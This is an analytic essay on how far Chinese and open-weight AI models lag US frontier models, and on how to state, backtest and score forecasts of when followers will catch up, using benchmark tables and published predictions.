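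The comparison holds only if followers cannot make progress alone. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is 6.5 months behind US laboratories with access to their models and would be 13 months behind without it. Suppose also that its own compute and algorithms keep improving at the pace of the frontier before US laboratories slowed down. If US laboratories stopped completely, the Chinese one would reach their level within 13 months and then pass it. If they continued at half speed, it would overtake them after 26 months. At that same half speed, a follower that was 6.5 months behind and did not depend on US models would overtake them after only 13 months.

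Dependence on the leader therefore doubles how long the United States can slow down before losing its lead, but that time is still limited. Strict chip controls would extend it further, because the Chinese laboratory could no longer improve as fast as the frontier did earlier.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on its form. ChinaTalk expects that limits on compute or on using AI to automate research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so even a large cut has a limited effect. In the model above, halving the leader's compute causes a one-time loss of 3.3 months of lead, as long as its compute then grows as fast as before. That is about half of a 6.5-month lead, so a second halving would remove the rest.

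In ChinaTalk's other scenario, US laboratories keep building at full speed but hold each model back for another six months. Chinese laboratories would then have older models to learn from. The true US lead might stay the same or grow, but it would appear to shrink when measured by public releases, which could create political pressure to abandon the policy.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for preserving the lead, since rivals close behind would push companies to skip safety work. It argues that closing the loopholes for chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure fits the model, in which an 11-fold advantage in compute, the figure Anthropic cites for stricter controls, gives a lead of almost 12 months. A 24-month lead would take a 150-fold advantage, or AI that speeds up the leader's own research, which Anthropic expects. If Anthropic is right, the leader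 would also lose this compounding advantage by slowing down, and ChinaTalk's estimates would be too optimistic. Still, a 24-month lead would leave more room to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would not decide the race, since China's strategy already allows for a lag in models while the country catches up in chips.

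A long slowdown could also change what followers do. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese report that Zhang banned distillation partly because he thought it could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass Claude. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to do original work. Copying is the quickest strategy while the frontier moves fast. If the frontier slowed, a follower would have less to copy and more reason to use its chips for its own research. Evidence gathered while the leaders were moving quickly therefore probably understates what followers could do alone.

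## Forecasts that followers will catch up: how to test them and how they have done

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, drew a straight line through the values since summer 2024 and extended it. The line reached zero lag on 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote. This forecast is easier to check than most forecasts of catch-up, which don't specify who will catch up, with what, or by whose measurements.

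### What a forecast has to say in advance

A testable forecast fixes six things before the outcome is known:

1. The follower. "China" and "open-weight models" are no longer interchangeable. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched in November 2026, is Chinese but closed, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals*.
2. The level, preferably the score of a named model. "The frontier" keeps moving, so a follower can reach the level the forecaster had in mind and still be behind.
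3. The evaluator. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max beats Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, but an independent evaluator may disagree.
4. The benchmark, including its version and settings.
5. The date.
6. The probability. Without one, a forecaster who was nearly certain and one who was guessing get the same mark.

Forecasters most often neglect the benchmark's settings, which can decide whether a forecast is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 without tools such as web search and code, as OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports. With tools, DeepSeek's model scored 63.9 and Opus 5 scored 63.6. A forecast that DeepSeek would match Opus 5 on this exam would be right if the models could use tools, but off by 19.5 points if they couldn't.

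The version of the index matters as much. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on version 4.3.2 of its index. It then rebuilt the index to keep laboratories from training on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. By early December, the same model scored 46 to 47 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A forecast that a Chinese model would score 50 by the end of the year came true in October but was false again in November.

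Even which country a model belongs to can be ambiguous. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks forecasters how far the United States will lead on three AI benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch AI listed DeepMind's models under both the UK and the US in its comparison of China and the US, and under the US alone in a later table. If Gemini 3 Pro had counted as British, the US would have lost its lead over the rest of the world in November 2025.

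A better forecast might read: "There is a 60 percent chance that, in the first table of ECI scores that Epoch AI publishes after 31 March 2027, a model from a Chinese developer will score at least as high as Claude Fable 5 does in that table." Because both scores come from the same table, later changes to the scale would not affect the comparison. Fable 5 is also a safer target than Mythos Preview, which had no official ECI score when forecasters began using it as one. The forecaster should also state how the forecast will be judged if Epoch AI stops publishing the index or leaves out the newest Chinese models.

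### The same lag as last time

A forecast with a good record may still be useless if a much simpler method would have done as well. The natural baseline is to assume that the next lag will equal the last one. In October 2025, Epoch AI's headline figure for the average lag of open-weight models was three months. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average of four months. Someone who had repeated the old figure would have been wrong by only one month, and part of that error may come from a change in Epoch AI's method.

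Many forecasts predict when a follower will reach a particular level. For these, the baseline is the time the follower took to match the last level it reached. The table gives this time for Chinese models on the ECI, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates. The last two rows use scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3.

| Frontier model | First Chinese model with at least its score | Months between releases |
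|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Qwen3 235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Qwen3 235B Thinking, July 2025 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |

Some of these times may be too long, because Epoch AI has not scored every Chinese model and an unscored model could have reached the level earlier. The times are longer than most of the backward-looking lags for the same releases because, as in the threshold study, they are measured from each level in turn.

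### Testing a method on the past

A backtest shows how well a method would have worked if someone had used it earlier. For forecasts of catch-up, it would go like this:

1. Choose regular forecast dates, such as the first day of every quarter since 2024.
2. For each date, collect only the releases and scores that were public by then, from archived copies of the index.
3. Apply each method to those data. One method repeats the last lag, another extends a trend line, and a third might take the median of a panel of forecasters.
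4. Compare each forecast with what happened. Keep the levels that no follower has matched yet in the record, marked as unresolved.
5. Compare each method's average error with the baseline's error on the same dates.

The second step is the hardest. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores whenever new results arrive, and yaroslavvb applied the June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index to models from as early as 2023. Backtesting a 2024 forecast on such data uses information about which tests would matter in 2026, which can make a method look better than it would have been at the time.

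The table above allows a rough version of this test. The baseline assumes that the next lag will be the same as the last one. Qwen3 matched Gemini 2.5 Pro after 4.0 months, so the baseline would have predicted that a Chinese model would match o3 in mid-August 2025. None did until late January 2026, so the forecast was 5.4 months too early. The next three forecasts would have been about 1.0, 0.5 and 1.3 months too late. The average error is two months, most of it from o3. This exercise uses 2026 scores, which breaks the rule in step 2, and it covers only four cases. Still, a forecaster who does not usually get within two months of the right date adds little to the baseline.

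### Scoring a date and a range

If a forecast names a single date, its error is the number of months between that date and the event. If the date has passed and the event still has not happened, the error is at least the time since that date.

For a range, checking whether the event fell inside is not enough, since a range of ten years would nearly always succeed. Statisticians use an interval score that also penalises width. For a 90 percent range it is

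score = width + 20 × distance outside the range,

and a lower score is better. The factor of 20 makes it costly for forecasters to give a narrower range than they believe in.

Two forecasts that scaling01 made in July 2026 show the effect. Both estimate when a Chinese model will reach 161 points on the ECI, the estimated level of Mythos Preview. The trend of the best Chinese models gives a 90 percent range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, which is 5.7 months wide. The trend of Moonshot's models alone gives a range from 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027, which is 3.5 months wide. If Moonshot gets there first, on 7 March 2027, the wider range scores 5.7, while the narrower one misses by 13 days (0.43 months) and scores 3.5 + 20 × 0.43 ≈ 12. If Moonshot gets there first in January instead, both ranges include the date, and the narrower one has the better score, 3.5 against 5.7.

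The usual measure of a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better: a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. One result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because events with a probability of 90 percent should fail to happen one time in ten.

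### Levels that nobody has matched yet

Averages of past lags make followers look faster than they are, because analysts can calculate a lag only after a follower reaches a given level. The averages leave out levels that followers have not yet reached, including those taking longest. These cases are censored, meaning that analysts know the lag exceeds a certain number of months but not by how much.

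Leaving out lags that have not yet ended can make the average too low. In three finished cases from earlier tests, DeepSeek's R1 followed o1-preview after 4.3 months, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and GLM-5.2 six months behind, for an average of 6.1 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If no Chinese model had matched it by 4 December, that lag had already lasted 7.9 months. Counting it as if it had ended that day raises the average to 6.6 months, which is only a lower limit. If a Chinese model matches it in March 2027, after 11 months, the average will be 7.3 months.

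These four cases come from different yardsticks, so the averages illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate China's lag.

Leaving out the unfinished case also distorts shares. Two of the three finished lags, or 67 percent, lasted six months or less. But Mythos Preview, the unfinished case, has gone unmatched for more than six months, so the correct share is two out of four, or 50 percent. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, handles unfinished cases at every duration. It counts only the cases that were still open and under observation at that point.

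The ECI table shows the same bias on a single measure. By the end of 2025, Chinese models had matched the levels of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, after an average of 5.6 months. They had not yet matched o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 Pro, which eventually took an average of 8.2 months. A forecast based only on the finished cases would have been more than two months too early on average. Epoch AI did point out at the time that no Chinese model had passed o3, but a reader who saw only an average lag would have missed that.

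The opposite mistake is to treat every open case as a sign that the follower has stalled. Nobody had matched GPT-6.2 Astra two and a half weeks after its release on 17 November 2026, but that is no evidence of a longer lag.

### Are the laggards growing faster?

Economists have long asked whether poor countries catch up with rich ones, and they use two tests. Beta convergence means poorer countries grow faster than richer ones. Sigma convergence means the spread of incomes across countries shrinks. Beta convergence can occur without sigma convergence, because new shocks can push countries apart again, or a fast-growing laggard can overtake the leaders and open a new gap.

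Under the pure-lag model with a steady frontier, every follower gains as many points a year as the leader, so the gaps stay the same. A forecast that followers will catch up with the leader therefore assumes beta convergence.

scaling01 comes close to the beta test. Since some point between August and October 2025, the measured progress of Chinese laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index has been faster than that of American ones. The index stops at 100, which could slow down whoever is ahead, but Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak speeds after a correction for this. Applying the economists' two tests to AI developers, as in the table below, is a new and rough exercise. It uses each developer's best ECI score by the end of May in two successive years.

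| Developer | May 2025 | May 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 147.3 | 159.4 | 12.1 |
| Google | 144.9 | 156.6 | 11.7 |
| Anthropic | 143.4 | 156.2 | 12.8 |
| xAI | 141.2 | 154.3 | 13.1 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.1 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek | 142.2 | 146.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral | 135.3 | 135.3, no newer score | 0 |

The first five developers pass both tests. They gained about three-quarters of a point more for each point they were behind in 2025, although Meta accounts for most of this pattern. The spread of their scores, measured by standard deviation, fell from 4.9 points to 1.7.

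But these five are the ones that commentators still regarded as near the frontier in spring 2026. With DeepSeek and Mistral included, the extra gain shrinks to about an eighth of a point for each point of deficit, and the spread grows from 4.8 points to 7.7.

The larger group overstates the divergence because Epoch AI had no score yet for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and its table leaves out models that Mistral released after May 2025. The scores also come from two editions of the table, which can differ by more than a point for the same model. The true divergence is probably between the two groups' results, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on which followers are included.

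Growth economics had a well-known case of this error. In 1986, William Baumol found strong convergence among 16 industrialised countries since 1870. Two years later, Bradford De Long objected that Baumol's list consisted of countries that had become rich. When De Long instead chose countries that had looked promising in 1870, most of the convergence disappeared. Anyone testing whether AI laboratories catch up has to choose them in the same way, from those that looked like serious followers at the start, which in 2023 would have included Inflection AI.

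Measurement error can also look like beta convergence. If a developer's first score is too low by chance, its next score will probably be closer to the truth, and the difference will look like fast growth. ECI scores have intervals of ten points or more, so part of any low scorer's apparent catch-up may be a correction of an earlier error.

### The forecasts on record

Forecasts also come from public statements, a scenario and a general argument, as well as from trend lines and forecasting platforms. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described the race between a US and a Chinese developer month by month. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* records a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will take first place on a major leaderboard. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026)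 reports that in June 2026 the head of Z.ai told Elon Musk that the company's GLM models would be "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027. Musk's own forecast was for that quarter.

| Forecast | Method | What should happen | When | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dborin | Straight line through past lags | Open-weight lag reaches zero on the Artificial Analysis index | 3 December 2026 | Failed |
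| scaling01, China | Trend of the best Chinese models | 161 points on the ECI | 7 March 2027, range 28 December to 18 June | Open |
| scaling01, Moonshot | Trend of one laboratory | 161 points on the ECI | 23 December 2026, range 7 November to 22 February | Open |
| scaling01, Z.ai | Trend of one laboratory | 161 points on the ECI | 31 December 2026, range 24 October to 21 April | Open |
| scaling01, Moonshot and Anthropic | Two trends | Moonshot overtakes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index | February 2027 | Open, but the index has changed |
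| Metaculus | Median of forecasters | US lead of 2.4, 2.9 and 3.1 months on three benchmarks | 1 January 2027 | Open, probably too low |
| Head of Z.ai | None given | GLM is "Mythos-class" | By 31 December 2026 | Open, level undefined |
| Musk | None given | The same class | By 31 March 2027 | Open, level undefined |
| State of AI | Judgement | A Chinese laboratory leads a major general leaderboard | October 2026 | Not met on the Artificial Analysis index |
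| *AI 2027* | Scenario | China's best developer is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About right |
| Gwern Branwen, 2024 | Argument | Followers can copy a breakthrough quickly | No date | Impossible to score |

**The level of Mythos Preview.** scaling01 forecasts that Moonshot will reach this level on 23 December and Z.ai on 31 December, but that China will not reach it until March. These dates contradict one another, because China reaches a level as soon as its first laboratory does. The March date comes from a line through all leading Chinese releases, which rises more slowly than the lines for the two laboratories. scaling01 chose those two partly because they were growing fastest, so the selection problem arises again and is a reason to trust the March date more.

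The estimated score of Mythos Preview is a bigger source of error, because scaling01's interval for it runs from 158 to 166. Kimi K3 was on the Chinese trend line at 155.5 points in July, and the line reaches 161 almost eight months later, so it rises about 8.5 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 158 around the end of October 2026 and 166 in October 2027.

The baseline, which assumes the same lag as last time, gives an earlier date than any of these trends. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.2 Pro after 7.1 months, and the same lag from 7 April ends on 10 November 2026. If no Chinese model had reached the level by early December, scaling01's March forecast was already doing better than the baseline.

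Kimi K3.1 Pro is the model most likely to have reached it. 송 (2026) reported in *키미 K3.1 프로* that in October it scored two points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 looked much better on that index than on the ECI, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the index cannot settle a forecast about the ECI.

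In their exchange about "Mythos-class" models, neither Musk nor the head of Z.ai named a test, so each could claim to have won. If the standard is building individual attacks, Z.ai kept its promise in August with GLM-5.3, at least in Anthropic's tests, but the model was still far behind the newest closed models in long simulated attacks. Unless Z.ai names an independent test, its deadline will probably pass without a clear answer.

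The 101 forecasters on a Metaculus question expected a median US lead of 2.39 months on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, 2.93 months on FrontierMath and 3.05 months on a benchmark of top capabilities. These medians come from an October 2025 copy of the question. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, so the forecasters expected a much shorter lag than that baseline.

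For FrontierMath, this bet looks poor. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have improved, but Moonshot's results for it do not include FrontierMath. The answer also depends on whether "ahead" means a backward-looking or a forward-looking lead. Evaluators can measure a backward-looking lead on 1 January. A forward-looking lead lasts until another country catches up, but Metaculus has scheduled the resolution for 1 June 2027, when the full length of any lead longer than five months would still be unknown.

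**First place on a leaderboard.** State of AI explains more clearly than most forecasters what would count. The leaderboard has to be major and cover general ability rather than a narrow task, and the lead has to survive routine updates. These rules exclude Kimi K3's first place in web design and GLM-5.2's in agentic coding. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 reached third place in July and K3.1 Pro reached fourth in October. State of AI's page also lists Chinese models in the top five of LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, but not in first place.

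The same page lists a fast-follower forecast that did come true, namely that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". R1 did so, by less than a point on each of the three benchmarks that the page cites. The forecast was easier to meet because it didn't specify how many benchmarks R1 had to win or by how much. If it had required a win on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported, it would have failed, because R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11.

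In the ***AI 2027*** scenario, the leading Chinese developer is about six months behind in mid-2026, and Chinese spies steal a US model in early 2027. The six-month lag is close to CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 and to the roughly five months for Kimi K3 on the ECI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that events have moved about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, but that estimate covers AI progress as a whole and doesn't measure China's progress separately.

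At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, six months of real progress equals only about four months of progress in the scenario. China's lag therefore matched the forecast in time but was smaller in capability. If the rest of the scenario is slowed by the same proportion, the theft moves from February 2027 to about the beginning of 2028. This conversion is very loose, because the timing of a theft does not depend only on the speed of research.

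Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in 2024 that rivals can quickly reproduce a breakthrough once someone has shown that it works, so winning a race to advanced AI would bring only a short lead. The spread of reasoning training a few months after o1 fits this well. But he was arguing about strategy and did not define "quickly" for any benchmark, so both R1's 4.3 months and the 9.4 months that Chinese models needed to match o3 could count as support. Testing the argument would require a numerical forecast, such as that followers will match at least three-quarters of new frontier levels within nine months.

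### Why the lag did not reach zero on 3 December

No open-weight model matched the best closed one on 3 December. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, a gap of 18, according to Tom's Hardware. EconoTimes puts the gap at 11 to 12 points, but its article may have mixed scores from the old and new versions of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points on the old version, 11 more than K3.1 Pro had on the new one.

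Dborin forecast the lag, a measure more favourable to open models than the gap. On the old index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 points, between GPT-6 Astra's 53 and Opus 5.5's 58. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters. K3.1 Pro was therefore 1.0 to 1.6 months behind when Moonshot announced it on 23 October. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and by 3 December the lag had grown to between 2.4 and 3.0 months.

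The baseline, which repeats the latest known lag, did better than the straight line. When Dborin wrote, the latest open-weight leader was about 3.4 months behind by yaroslavvb's count. Repeating that figure would have given an error of 0.4 to 1.0 months, compared with 2.4 to 3.0 months for the straight line. These figures hold only if the old version of the index still ranks the models correctly. If the new version places K3.1 Pro below GPT-6 Astra, the lag was longer and the straight line's error was even larger.

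For a few days in October, the forecast nevertheless seemed on course. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 44 points on the same version of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro cut Moonshot's gap to Opus 5.5 from 14 points to 3 in one day. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) called it a historic release. But Moonshot had also been three points behind Anthropic's best model in July, on an earlier version of the index. Both three-point gaps were measured on days when Moonshot released a model, which is when a follower looks closest.

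The straight line was a poor method for three reasons. First, it depended heavily on its end points. In yaroslavvb's data, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. A line from there to DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 2.2 months in April 2026, reaches zero in mid-September 2026. Ending the line one release later, with GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months in June, moves that date to the end of March 2027, about half a year later.

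Extending the line to zero also meant assuming that the lag would keep falling at the same rate. To cut its lag from ten months to three, a follower has to learn faster from what others have already done, but to close the last three months it has to build the best model in the world, without a better one to learn from. The causes of the earlier fall therefore give no reason to expect the lag to reach zero.

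Finally, most of the fall in the lag came from coding. Dborin repeated his analysis on each of 18 benchmarks. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to only a month or two on the coding index, but the lag had grown moderately on most of the others. The coding lag was by then too short to fall by that much again.

Moonshot's own results for K3.1 Pro, published in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, are uneven in the same way. The US models in the table are Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

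| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The three US models |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA, office automation | 73.3 | 59.4 to 69.5 |
| SWE Marathon, long software projects | 51.7 | 42.5 to 46.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 70.0 | 57.2 to 67.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Diamond set, no tools | 39.4 | 55.1 to 65.8 |
| Program Bench, building whole programs | 31.5 | 50.0 to 65.0 |
| ExploitBench, attacks on software | 74.7 | 83.0 to 100 |

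If Moonshot's figures are right, an open-weight model had no lag behind these US models on the first three tests. It was clearly behind on the others, although part of the deficit on ExploitBench may be deliberate. Data from real use also suggest that a gap remains. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro came thirteenth in Agent Arena, which uses more than 17,500 working sessions to estimate how well models serve their users. It was the highest-ranked open-weight model.

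K3.1 Pro's fall from 55 to 47 points could mean that Moonshot had trained for the old index, since the new version was meant to make such training harder. But the new version may just contain more difficult tasks, in which case every model would have lost points. The test is whether K3.1 Pro lost more points than closed models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did. Fable 5.2 can't be used for this comparison because Anthropic released it only after K3.1 Pro's October score.

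Dborin had little confidence in his predicted date. He presented it partly as a joke, and the average lag across his 18 benchmarks was steady at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag on the main index was about half that average.
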